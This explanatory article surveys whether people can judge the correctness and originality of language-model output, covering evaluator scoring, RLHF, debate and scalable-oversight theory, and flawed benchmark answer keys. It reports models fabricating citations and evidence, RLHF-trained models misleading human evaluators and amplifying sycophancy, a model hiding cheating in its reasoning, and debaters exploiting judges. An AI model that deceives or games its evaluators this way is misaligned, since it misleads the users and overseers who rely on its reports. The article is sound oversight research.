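# Can people recognise correct and original work by language models?

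## What judging a model's output involves

Large language models are computer programs, trained on vast amounts of text, that write responses to questions and instructions. They produce mathematical proofs, research proposals, program code and medical advice. Whoever reads one of these texts has to decide whether it is correct and, if it presents an idea or a result, whether that is new. An evaluator is any person who makes these decisions, from a professor checking a proof to a patient asking about a rash. Researchers study how well evaluators decide and what misleads them, partly because developers train models on evaluators' judgments.

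A case from 2025 shows how much the two decisions can differ. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, both coding theory researchers, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a question they had been curious about for years. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes their account. One form of the question concerns n points, where a clique is any two or more of the points together with all the lines between them. The question is how short a list of graphs (patterns of lines between the points) can be if every clique must share an odd number of lines with at least one graph on the list. For three points, one graph is enough, because the triangle shares one line with each two-point clique and three with the three-point clique.

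GPT-5 quickly found that about n graphs suffice, then produced several faulty arguments that no shorter list would do. One of them cited a forum answer that did not exist. After Guruswami and Gopalan objected, the model produced a short, correct algebraic proof that the list needs at least n/2 graphs, rounded down. Working without the model, the two researchers then found a construction that meets the bound exactly, and believed they had settled an open question. They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same bound nearly three years earlier, with the same proof as GPT-5's.

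They needed some algebra and patience to check the proof line by line, but to judge whether it was new they needed to know of one short paper, which studying the proof would not have revealed. A claim of novelty covers everything anyone has written, so a single earlier source refutes it, while a failed search only makes it more likely. Such sources can be very hard to find. Bubeck and colleagues describe a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose solution was in a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor the question. The answer to another question was a side remark between two theorems. They call a failed search by a capable model a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists, which seems about right.

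### Novelty and insight

The proof was new to Guruswami and Gopalan, but it already existed. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. The idea is also historically creative if, so far as we know, nobody had it before. Her example of psychological creativity is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) uses the example of Newton, whose calculus would be creative even if Leibniz had reached it first.

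Boden distinguished psychological novelty, where an idea is new to the person who came up with it, from historical novelty, where nobody has had the idea before. With a model's output, it makes sense to also count an idea as psychologically novel if it is new to the reader, since it is hard to establish whether the model reproduced it from its training text or arrived at it afresh. Readers notice without trying when an idea is new to them, but they have to look up whether it is historically new.

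Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, because even a random string of letters can be new. Boden adds that it must surprise. For judging models' research, an insight can be defined more strictly as a claim or idea that is historically new, correct, not obvious to specialists, and useful beyond the case at hand. The last two conditions are needed because it is easy to produce a claim that is both new and correct. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that anyone can chain a few well-known facts into a new and true one.

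GPT-5's final proof in the clique problem is correct but not original. An earlier argument in the same conversation, which would have raised the bound to n, is incorrect because it relies on the false claim that a certain function never gives two inputs the same output.

A correct result can fall short of an insight because it is obvious to experts. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a paper on gradient descent, the standard method of minimising a function by repeated steps downhill. The paper was about how large the steps can be while keeping each drop in the function's value no bigger than the one before. Its first version proved that steps up to 1/L are safe and that steps above 1.75/L are not, where L measures how fast the slope can change. In under eighteen minutes the model proved that steps up to 1.5/L are safe, and Bubeck checked the proof. A second version of the paper had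 already reached 1.75/L, so the model's result was weaker than what was already known. Even without that version, the result would have fallen short of an insight, because Bubeck estimated that some experts would have needed only hours to find it, and most a few days.

An answer can also meet the first three conditions without leading to further results. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects on which much encryption relies. The National Security Agency had supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, without explaining them, and according to legend they encoded a joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that a team at Anthropic traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. He confirmed this by reimplementing the algorithm. His bounty for the answer had gone unclaimed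 for three years, which is good evidence that nobody had published it. The finding rules out one theory of how the agency might have rigged the curves. Beyond that, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) calls it a "fun closing chapter" that requires no action.

A much stronger candidate came in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network that stays connected no matter which single link is removed, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Alon says in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) that the problem had received considerable attention over the years and that the proof is surprisingly short. Specialists had tried to prove the conjecture for half a century, which is very strong evidence that the proof is new and non-obvious.

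Most cases are less clear. Whether a claim is new or correct is a matter of fact, even when nobody can establish it, but obviousness and usefulness come in degrees, and experts disagree about them partly because their tastes differ. The RAND commentary predicts that some experts will call a model's ideas groundbreaking while others dismiss them as obvious, and that non-experts will be unable to tell who is right. When Abram Demski asked on the forum LessWrong in 2025 for confirmed cases of novel insight by a language model, one person replied that any example can be argued against.

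### Scoring a judgement

Researchers measure how well evaluators judge by comparing the evaluators' verdicts with the ground truth, the independently established right answer. For correctness, this may come from an answer key, a calculation or a computer-checked proof. For originality, it comes from a literature search and remains provisional.

Suppose that an evaluator reads 200 answers, of which 160 are right. The counts below are invented.

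| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Answer is wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The 24 wrong answers that the evaluator accepted are false positives, and the 10 right answers that it rejected are false negatives. The verdict was correct in 166 of 200 cases, or 83 percent, only three percentage points more than a person would score by accepting every answer unread. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, is 24 out of 40, or 60 percent, and this figure matters most to anyone who relies on the evaluator to catch errors.

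With the same rates, a larger share of accepted items are wrong when good items are rare, as new ideas probably are. If only 10 of 200 ideas were new, an evaluator with these rates would accept about 9 of them along with 114 old ones, so more than nine in ten of the accepted ideas would be old. Reporting only the share of good items found can hide this problem. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, in which an automatic reference checker found at least 95 percent of its targets in both a generated and a real collection, but the share of its positive verdicts that were correct fell from 95 to 75 percent.

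Evaluators are also more confident in some verdicts than in others. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 90 percent confident in each of a set of verdicts, about 90 percent of them turn out correct. If only 60 percent do, the person is overconfident and will not know which verdicts to check again.

Reliability measures how far people rating the same item agree, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The usual measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, which can be high. Two evaluators who each accepted 87 percent of answers at random, the acceptance rate in the table, would agree on 77 percent of them. One system in Zhang and colleagues' survey matched experts' novelty labels on 81 percent of 32 ideas, or 0.59 after correcting for chance. Raters who agree can also both be wrong,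 as Guruswami and Gopalan were when they agreed that their result was new.

A good record of judging one property also doesn't carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a benchmark for machine-written literature surveys. A study with experts supported the benchmark's scores for structure and content but provided no such support for its separate citation scores. By the same reasoning, a mathematician's record of spotting faulty proofs is weak evidence of how well they spot unoriginal ones.

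### Human judgement in the training of models

Developers use people's verdicts to shape what models write. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

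The reward model gives each answer a number r. To connect the numbers with people's choices, researchers commonly assume what *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies as a Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores counts:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that leads by 2 has about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If evaluators tend to pick a persuasive wrong answer over a clumsy right one, the reward model will score the persuasive one higher, and the language model will produce more answers like it.

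In 2022, the method nonetheless improved truthfulness on balance. On tasks where the answer had to stay within a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

RLHF has since become one stage of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) also describes a newer kind of training on "verifiable rewards", for tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the result. Training still relies on human preferences for qualities that are hard to quantify. People's judgement therefore matters most where no automatic check exists, which is largely the case for originality.

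Judging a model's output gets harder as models overtake the people who judge them. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise models that know more or can do more than they do. One such method is debate, in which two models or people argue for opposing answers before an evaluator. Much of this work relies on the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

### Kinds of evidence

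Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations of automated research by the strength of the claim each can support. The claims range from surface plausibility, the weakest, through correctness on a defined task, to scientific contribution, the strongest. Most of the works they selected establish correctness on a task. They list establishing scientific contribution as a direction for future work.

Tests with known answers give the clearest results, like those in the table above. But somebody must already be able to answer the questions, which excludes outputs that no person could have produced, where the problem is most acute. Knowing the answer can also distort judgement. One commenter on Demski's post discussed a system that gave biologists five hypotheses, one of which matched a finding they had not yet published, and objected that with enough hypotheses, one is likely to sound like the answer.

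Researchers test misleading cues by varying one feature of an answer, such as its length or how confident it sounds, while keeping the substance fixed. These experiments can show that a cue causes errors, but it is harder to estimate how often it does so in ordinary use, because the altered texts may not resemble what models normally write.

Ratings of originality often have no ground truth to be checked against, and a rater who does not know the earlier work can report only psychological novelty, meaning that the idea is new to the rater. In blind expert reviews, specialists rate proposals without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. They still have to rate a plan before anyone has carried it out, and a plan that looks new may not work. In one set of research competitions that Zhang and colleagues discuss, novelty ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the methods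 performed. Literature checks compare an idea directly with its possible sources, but they are conclusive only when they find one. In trials of methods that help evaluators, researchers usually have to create the gap in knowledge artificially, for instance by withholding a text from the evaluator, and an artificial gap may have different effects from a real one.

Case reports can cover results at the frontier of research, which none of the controlled studies can easily do, but they are not a random sample. Many of Bubeck's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and the group chose which cases to print. Bubeck did record that the step-size experiment was his first attempt of its kind, a detail that most such reports lack. Another commenter on Demski's post described a mathematics paper whose authors had picked out a model's elegant proof from a lot of poor output. Demski's leading example was a rumour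 about a chemist who got a failing synthesis to work by following a model's advice, then searched for an earlier source of the idea and found none. Even if the story is true, nobody knows how many other chemists received advice that failed.

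## Theoretical arguments on whether checking is easier than producing

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku to show how checking can be easier than producing. Solving a sudoku takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates, but checking a filled grid is trivial because the checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

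Complexity theorists study this difference by asking how the work grows with the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, NP includes the question of whether a sudoku of any given size has a solution, because a filled grid is such a proof. Every question in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, so that no fast method can find some answers that are easy to check, but nobody has proved this.

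### Leike's case for delegating research

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposes using models to do alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to act as people intend. His first premise is that people only need a model good enough at this research to make faster progress than they can, and don't have to work out alone how to align systems far more capable than themselves. His second is that judging the research takes much less effort than doing it. If so, researchers can leave most of the research to models, spend their own time judging it, and train the models on their verdicts. When the work becomes too hard for an unaided person to judge, other models can help, for instance by pointing out flaws.

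Leike supports the claim that checking is easier than producing with examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Employers judge their staff's work in a fraction of the time the staff spend doing it. He concedes that some products are hard for buyers to judge. Nutritional supplements, for example, often lack the promised ingredients, and buyers would need a laboratory test to find out.

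His most relevant example is peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. In an experiment at the conference, separate committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent. That would put the agreement beyond chance at only about 0.39, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

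Leike also lists tasks that are easier to do than to check. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work designed to deceive may be especially hard to check. A malicious model could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. If reviewers cannot safely run code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

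### Wentworth's objections

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that checking is easier than producing. He argues that the example of NP supports it only for problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing such a program is easy, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

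Several people replied that a checker doesn't have to accept whatever arrives. Someone who wants a program that halts can demand one that obviously does, or one with a proof, and reject everything else. In another example from the same discussion, multiplying two large primes is easy, but a person who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also hands over the primes, the checker can multiply them and test that each is prime, which a computer does quickly. How easy checking is therefore depends largely on whether the producer can supply a proof, and there is no short proof that nobody has had an idea before.

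Claims that something is absent are often hard to check. Wentworth says that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. One commenter explained that an attacker can hide a weakness in a single place, while the defender has to search everywhere. The commenter suggested having a second model do the searching, since a correct claim that some code has a particular weakness is usually easy to confirm. After looking at results from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, the commenter thought that lay people could recognise the tricks quickly once someone pointed them out.

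Wentworth answered that if some flaws were hard to recognise even then, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they don't exist. The commenter proposed looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes about software by carrying out the attack. That seems the better approach where such a test exists. But, as another participant objected, fixing flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left.

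Wentworth also argues that people are bad at commissioning work they don't understand. He illustrates this with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink. Such a client can't tell whether the request makes sense and may not notice when the result is useless. Trial and error won't help, because it depends on noticing errors. He therefore advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to get better at it themselves, and expects even partial knowledge to help.

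Critics replied that people who couldn't recognise a good solution would be no better off doing the research themselves. Leike similarly argues that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. These arguments are a good answer to those who would rather leave the research to people, but they are no reason to expect delegation to succeed. Checking can also be easier than producing and still be too hard. For example, if a proof takes a specialist a year to find and a month to check, a reader with only an afternoon cannot judge it.

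### Checking by results and checking by argument

The difficulty of checking research depends partly on what people can check it against. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research on this basis in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). In some research, success means improving a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, experts have to interpret results, but new experiments or mathematical checks can correct them. In conceptual research, experts can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

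Alignment research includes both normal science and conceptual research. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, researchers trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that it kept cheating but hid it. Other researchers can repeat an experiment like this, but they have no comparable test for conceptual research, such as an early analysis of how future systems might go wrong or an overall argument that a new system is safe.

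Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about delegating the experimental work, and suggests using experiments to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. He doubts that such methods can always make up for a lack of expertise. A large team of average online workers would probably be unable to judge a new result in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to models debate it.

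People also judge work by how it came about. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, but a superintelligent suspect could. Researchers usually have good evidence that their colleagues are trying to get things right, but Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for models. A LessWrong commenter on his essay adds that progress in making models more capable ultimately shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while people have only fallible judgement to evaluate alignment.

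*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even models with no hidden aims could produce a convincing but false case that a new system is safe. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake in that case.

They also warn that many separately sound studies can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but one in five if they all rest on the same assumption and it has a one-in-five chance of being false. Studies produced by copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions and blind spots, and a reviewer who reads the studies one by one may never notice them.

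### What a perfect debate could settle

A formal result about debate suggests that help from models could in principle let a judge answer much harder questions than the judge could alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models take turns making short statements and a human judge picks the winner. For the analysis, a computer program that runs in polynomial time replaces the human. The program alone can answer the questions in P. If a model offers proofs for it to check, it can also answer the questions in NP. Letting a second model attack the first model's statement adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy, and so does each further reply.

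If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H such that the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

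Each x is a statement. The debater arguing for "yes" chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and the opponent chooses the rest. The condition means that the debater arguing for "yes" can win no matter what the opponent says.

Irving and his co-authors illustrate this by counting primes. There are about 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to test one by one. Alice states how many of them are prime, and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The judge only has to check that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is false, at least one of the counts is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and the process repeats. After 100 rounds only a single number is in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Bob can always expose a false total if he knows the true counts, so Alice does best by telling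 the truth.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge also needs to read very little. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the computation consists of s basic logical operations, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to locate the disputed step and check its output against its two inputs. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits.

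These results require a judge who follows a fixed procedure without error, questions with definite answers, and debaters who play perfectly, so that an honest debater always finds the winning reply. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes only an analogy. Their hopes for real debates rest on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested in each setting. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. The 2018 theorem does not cover how real models would learn to play perfectly.

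Honest debaters may also know that a claim is false without being able to show it. Leike discusses a false claim that a large number is prime. A statistical test can quickly reveal that it isn't, but finding a divisor to show the judge may be infeasible. He replies that a model could explain the test, but accepts that models may have reliable hunches that they can't explain. People would then have to throw out correct work along with incorrect work. Bowkis and colleagues object that debate breaks a claim into steps of deduction, while a safety assessment has to combine uncertain pieces of evidence whose errors may be related.

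Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace the flawless judge with a person who questions a single model about a claim and may make mistakes when checking it. The person accepts the claim after enough passed checks, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. If a false claim has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing each check, allowing for the person's mistakes, then its chance of passing five checks is at most 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, whatever the model says.

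But every check also adds a risk of rejecting a true claim. Suppose that in each round the model answers adequately with probability 0.98 and the person then checks the answer correctly with probability 0.95. Over five rounds, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least (0.98 × 0.95)⁵, or about 70 percent. Ten rounds would cut the risk of accepting a false claim to 0.1 percent, but would also lower the minimum chance of accepting a true one to 49 percent.

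Splitting the work into smaller checks can help, because people are less likely to get easy checks wrong. In a matrix multiplication example, five small random checks met both error targets, while redoing the multiplication with the same effort did not. The example assumes figures for the difficulty of each check, and the study had no human participants.

The guarantee is also weak when a check has little chance of exposing an error. If a conference schedule violates one of its 100 requirements, checking one at random finds the problem only 1 time in 100. An opponent in a debate could point directly to the violated requirement. Because the theory covers only statements that are definitely true or false, it can't be used to judge how useful an idea is.

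### Rare insights and unreliable ratings

Insights are even rarer than new ideas, so an evaluator with a much lower false positive rate than in the earlier example would still accept mostly ideas that are not insights. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ideas are insights, and that an evaluator accepts 80 percent of the insights and 20 percent of the rest. The evaluator then accepts 16 insights and 196 other ideas, so only 7.5 percent of the accepted ideas are insights. That is nearly four times the original share of 2 percent, so the evaluator is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but any single accepted idea is still unlikely to be an insight.

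Recognising more of the insights would barely help. If the evaluator accepted all 20, the share would rise only to 9.3 percent. The false positive rate matters far more, as these figures show for an evaluator who still accepts 16 of the 20 insights:

| False positive rate | Other ideas accepted | Insights among accepted ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 98 | 14% |
| 5% | 49 | 25% |
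| 1.6% | 16 | 50% |

The false positive rate has to fall to about 1.6 percent before half of the accepted ideas are insights. Using several evaluators could in principle achieve this. If three evaluators with the original rates made independent errors, and an idea needed all three votes, they would accept about 10 insights and 8 other ideas. But their errors may not be independent, because the same impressive wording may mislead all three.

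Ratings on a scale lead to a related problem, called regression to the mean. A rating reflects an idea's true quality plus some error, and the ideas with the highest ratings tend to be those with the luckiest errors. If the errors are random and unrelated to quality, and quality and errors both follow bell curves, then

expected true standing = reliability × rated standing

where both standings are distances from the average, measured in standard deviations of the ratings. With a reliability of 0.4, an idea rated 2 standard deviations above average has an expected true standing of only 0.8.

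The gap between an idea's rating and its expected true standing grows as selection gets stricter. The top-rated of 1,000 ideas will typically have a rating about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but its expected true standing is only about 1.3. Averaging three independent ratings narrows the gap by raising the reliability from 0.4 to about 0.67, so a combined rating 2 standard deviations above average implies an expected standing of about 1.3. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share.

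### Selecting and training on a flawed judgement

Shared errors do more damage when people use ratings to select a model's outputs or to train the model. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's answers are wrong but so persuasive that evaluators rate them above everything else. Someone who generates a single answer has a 1 percent chance of getting one of these, but someone who generates 100 and keeps the top-rated one has a 63 percent chance, because that is the chance that the 100 include at least one.

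Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. They start with a model before RLHF and a reward r for each possible answer. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to

original probability × exp(β × r)

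where β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes such agreement more common exactly when g has a positive covariance with exp(β × r) among the original model's answers, meaning that the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β × r) than the others. When β is small, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups.

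For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20 percent of the time, and each agreeing answer earns one more point of reward than each correction. Training with β = 1 raises the agreement rate to about 40 percent, and β = 3 raises it to about 83 percent. If the original model almost never agreed with the mistake, training would have little agreement to amplify.

Average rewards can be misleading when training is stronger. Corrections may earn more on average while a few agreeing answers earn extremely high rewards. As β grows, those few answers gain weight and can eventually make agreement more common. Keeping the best of N answers has a similar effect, but it depends on how g varies with an answer's reward rank raised to the power N − 1. A small trial with weak selection could therefore miss a problem that appears under stronger selection.

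Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to the people whose preferences the reward model learned, who may favour answers that agree with the user. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from increasing.

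The covariance result holds for any feature of an answer, so g could also indicate that an answer puts old ideas in unfamiliar vocabulary. If evaluators rated such answers as more original than plainly worded new ideas, training on the ratings would make the model produce more of them. The evaluators' false positive rate, measured before training, would then underestimate how often they mistook the trained model's old ideas for original ones. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect that the mistakes remaining in models' research after training will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

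Debate doesn't remove this problem, because the debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a weaker model as the judge, describes this as the default outcome unless the trainers restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

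## Tests of whether people can tell correct answers from wrong ones

In a test with known answers, researchers show an evaluator an answer and ask whether it is right. Depending on the test, the evaluator has a few minutes per answer or no time limit, and may be able to search the web, consult a supplied text or run code. In many tests, researchers also ask how confident the evaluator is.

Researchers often make about half of the answers in these tests wrong, so that they have enough wrong answers to estimate a false positive rate. But people who have just seen several wrong answers will probably check the next one more carefully than people whose model is nearly always right, so such tests may understate how often people miss errors in ordinary use. Short time limits have the opposite effect, because people making important decisions in ordinary use can take longer.

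The ground truth usually comes from people who had more time or knowledge than the evaluators, so the tests measure how far hurried or inexpert judgement falls short of careful judgement.

### Specialist questions and faulty answer keys

In *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) set out to collect questions that a clever outsider could not answer even with a search engine. They paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry who had doctorates or were working towards them to write 448 four-option questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer the questions, as did people with similar training in other fields, who could search the web freely and typically spent more than half an hour on each question.

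The specialists chose the writer's answer 65 percent of the time. After reading the writer's explanation, some recognised that they had made clear mistakes, and leaving those out raises the figure to 74 percent. The outsiders scored 34 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to only about 12 percent of the questions.

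GPT-4, the strongest model that Rein and colleagues tested, scored 39 percent. In 2024, specialists recruited by OpenAI scored about 70 percent on a hard subset of the questions. By the end of 2025, the best models scored above 90 percent on the same subset. When one of these models and a specialist disagree about one of these questions, the model is more likely to be right.

The people in this test had to find answers, which may be harder than judging them. An outsider might recognise a good explanation as correct without being able to produce it. But an outsider who gets an answer without an explanation, or with one too technical to follow, can judge it by little more than how it sounds. Researchers have used the same gap between specialists and outsiders to test debate and other aids.

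Specialists also make mistakes when they write the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote and others reviewed. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI systems for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It used human experts and a model that searches the literature, and estimated that published evidence directly contradicts about 29 percent of the official answers to these questions. According to one official answer, the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, and theory predicts that it would not be a gas at room temperature.

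The process for reviewing and selecting the exam's questions made such errors likely. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also accepted only questions that leading models had got wrong, and a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 90 percent of the other 950. Then only 95 of those 950 are accepted, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, so about a third of the accepted questions have a wrong official answer.

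The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam later had experts recheck a set of its biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a review of the whole exam, in which about a quarter of the questions passed unchanged. The reviewers revised more than 1,100 others, sometimes changing only the wording or the explanation, and marked 689 as uncertain.

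Other exams have faulty answer keys too. In eight recent reviews of other groups' tests of models, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, verified one test, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). An evaluator who correctly rejects a faulty official answer is marked wrong, so if 18 percent of a key is wrong, even a perfect evaluator will score only 82 percent.

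### Answers trained to win approval

An evaluator's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. In theory, RLHF can make wrong answers more persuasive if people's ratings reward persuasiveness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF.

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages, mostly stories. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The answers treated as correct came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), so at 250 words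 a minute they could have read only about a fifth of it. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test for its problem. There were 34 tests per problem on average.

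Wen and colleagues trained small, 7-billion-parameter models using three rewards. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about its passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This was a fair imitation of human judging, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

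Evaluators accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after its training, although the share of correct answers barely rose. The table shows how often evaluators misjudged an answer and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
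| QuALITY, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by up to 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and by 18.3 points on APPS. Random guessing would give the wrong verdict half the time, so the QuALITY evaluators were only slightly better than chance before the model was trained. They were worse than chance after it was trained with the task-specific reward.

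Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained model's answers as on the original model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

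Evaluators' explanations suggest that the trained model misled them with more consistent arguments and better made-up evidence. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the untrained one's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Its arguments were also often inconsistent, and one started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In an argument about scientific publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

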